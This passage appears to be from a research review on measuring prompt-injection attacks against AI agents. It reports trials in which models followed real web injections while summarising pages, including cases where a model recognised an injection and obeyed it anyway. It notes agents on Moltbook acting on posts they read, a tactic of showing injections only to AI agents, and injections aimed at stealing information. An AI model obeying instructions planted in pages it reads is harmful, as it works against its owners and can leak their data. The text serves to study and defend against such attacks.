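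Theories that attacks are hidden usually imply that ordinary searches would find almost none of them. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a website could even show an injection only to particular AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a harmless page. The attack would then be absent from the crawl, so better labelling couldn't find it.

The theory can still be tested. If hidden text steers agents, they should sometimes do things their owners didn't request. Researchers could send closely monitored agents to the same pages and log every action. If 3,000 independent visits produced no unrequested action, the rate for that kind of agent and page would probably be below 0.1% per visit. Someone who still believed in widespread hidden attacks would have to explain why those agents were unaffected.

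### Testing models with real injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections found on the web. They chose 100 distinct injections, presented the page containing each one in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it. People checked all 5,200 outputs to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of just summarising the page.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection |
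|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) |
| Closed models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate for any combination of model group and format was 8%, for small models reading plain text.

Every model received the same pages in every format, so the team could measure the effect of format directly. Across all models, compliance was 3.9% with plain text and 1.1% with HTML, the page's source code. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that would show that an instruction was hidden. But the models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of HTML runs, often because the page was too long, so the low compliance with HTML is partly due to these failures rather than resistance to the injection. In six runs, a model identified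 the injection but still followed it.

The trials measure whether an injection changes a model's output, which a count can't show. They don't measure whether an agent would then send a message or delete a file. The team tested each distinct wording once, but 54 templates account for 95% of the injections it found, so the 1.6% isn't the success rate of a typical injection on the web. If the most common template worked unusually well or badly, weighting by frequency would change the rate.

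On the live site, Zenity Labs recorded agents acting on posts they had read, which is direct evidence of compliance.

### Comparing behaviour before and after rule changes

When a site changes its rules, researchers can compare what agents do before and after. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. On 14 February, the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main forum. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but their share of posts fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

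| Main forum | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency posts a day | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| Other posts a day (implied) | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | −79% |
| Cryptocurrency share | 40.5% | 35.7% | −4.8 points |

The published shares imply that other posts, to which the rule didn't apply, fell by 79%. A fall was likely anyway, because posting had surged on 11 and 12 February, just before the change. If cryptocurrency posts had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual number was 18% lower, and that is a better estimate of the rule's effect than the full 83% fall in cryptocurrency posts. The 18% still assumes that the two kinds of post would otherwise have moved together.

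Comparing the main forum with forums where the rule didn't apply would be a stronger test, provided the spam didn't move to those forums. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the rise in spam after 25 February came from the new puzzle or from the relaxed advice on following other agents, because both changes happened at the same time.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard constraints and ignore soft guidance, but some of their evidence doesn't fit. Around 1 March, agents were asked not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts then fell by about half. That request was an instruction in a file, not a technical limit. The paper's narrower observation, that agents act on items in the checklist they run at each visit, fits this case better.

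### Using counts to estimate exposure and set priorities

Trials give a success rate per exposure, so estimating the total risk also requires knowing how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose a million agents each read 1,000 random web pages a day. At eight injected pages per million, together they would encounter about 8,000 a day. If they followed 1.6% of the injections, about 130 attacks would succeed each day, although any one agent would follow an injection only about once in 20 years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, but the calculation illustrates the argument by Khodayari and colleagues that a low success rate can still matter.

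Counts also show where a defence would be most effective. A filter that recognised the 54 most common templates would catch 95% of the injections in that collection, at least until attackers changed their wording.

Setting priorities requires combining the count with the damage each success would do. Khodayari and colleagues found 8,894 injections meant to disrupt an AI system or degrade its output, mostly by making it produce nonsense, and only 13 meant to steal information. If agents encountered and obeyed both kinds at the same rate per injection, theft would be the larger problem only if one success did more than about 680 times as much damage as one disruption, which is quite possible if the stolen information is a password to a company's payment system.
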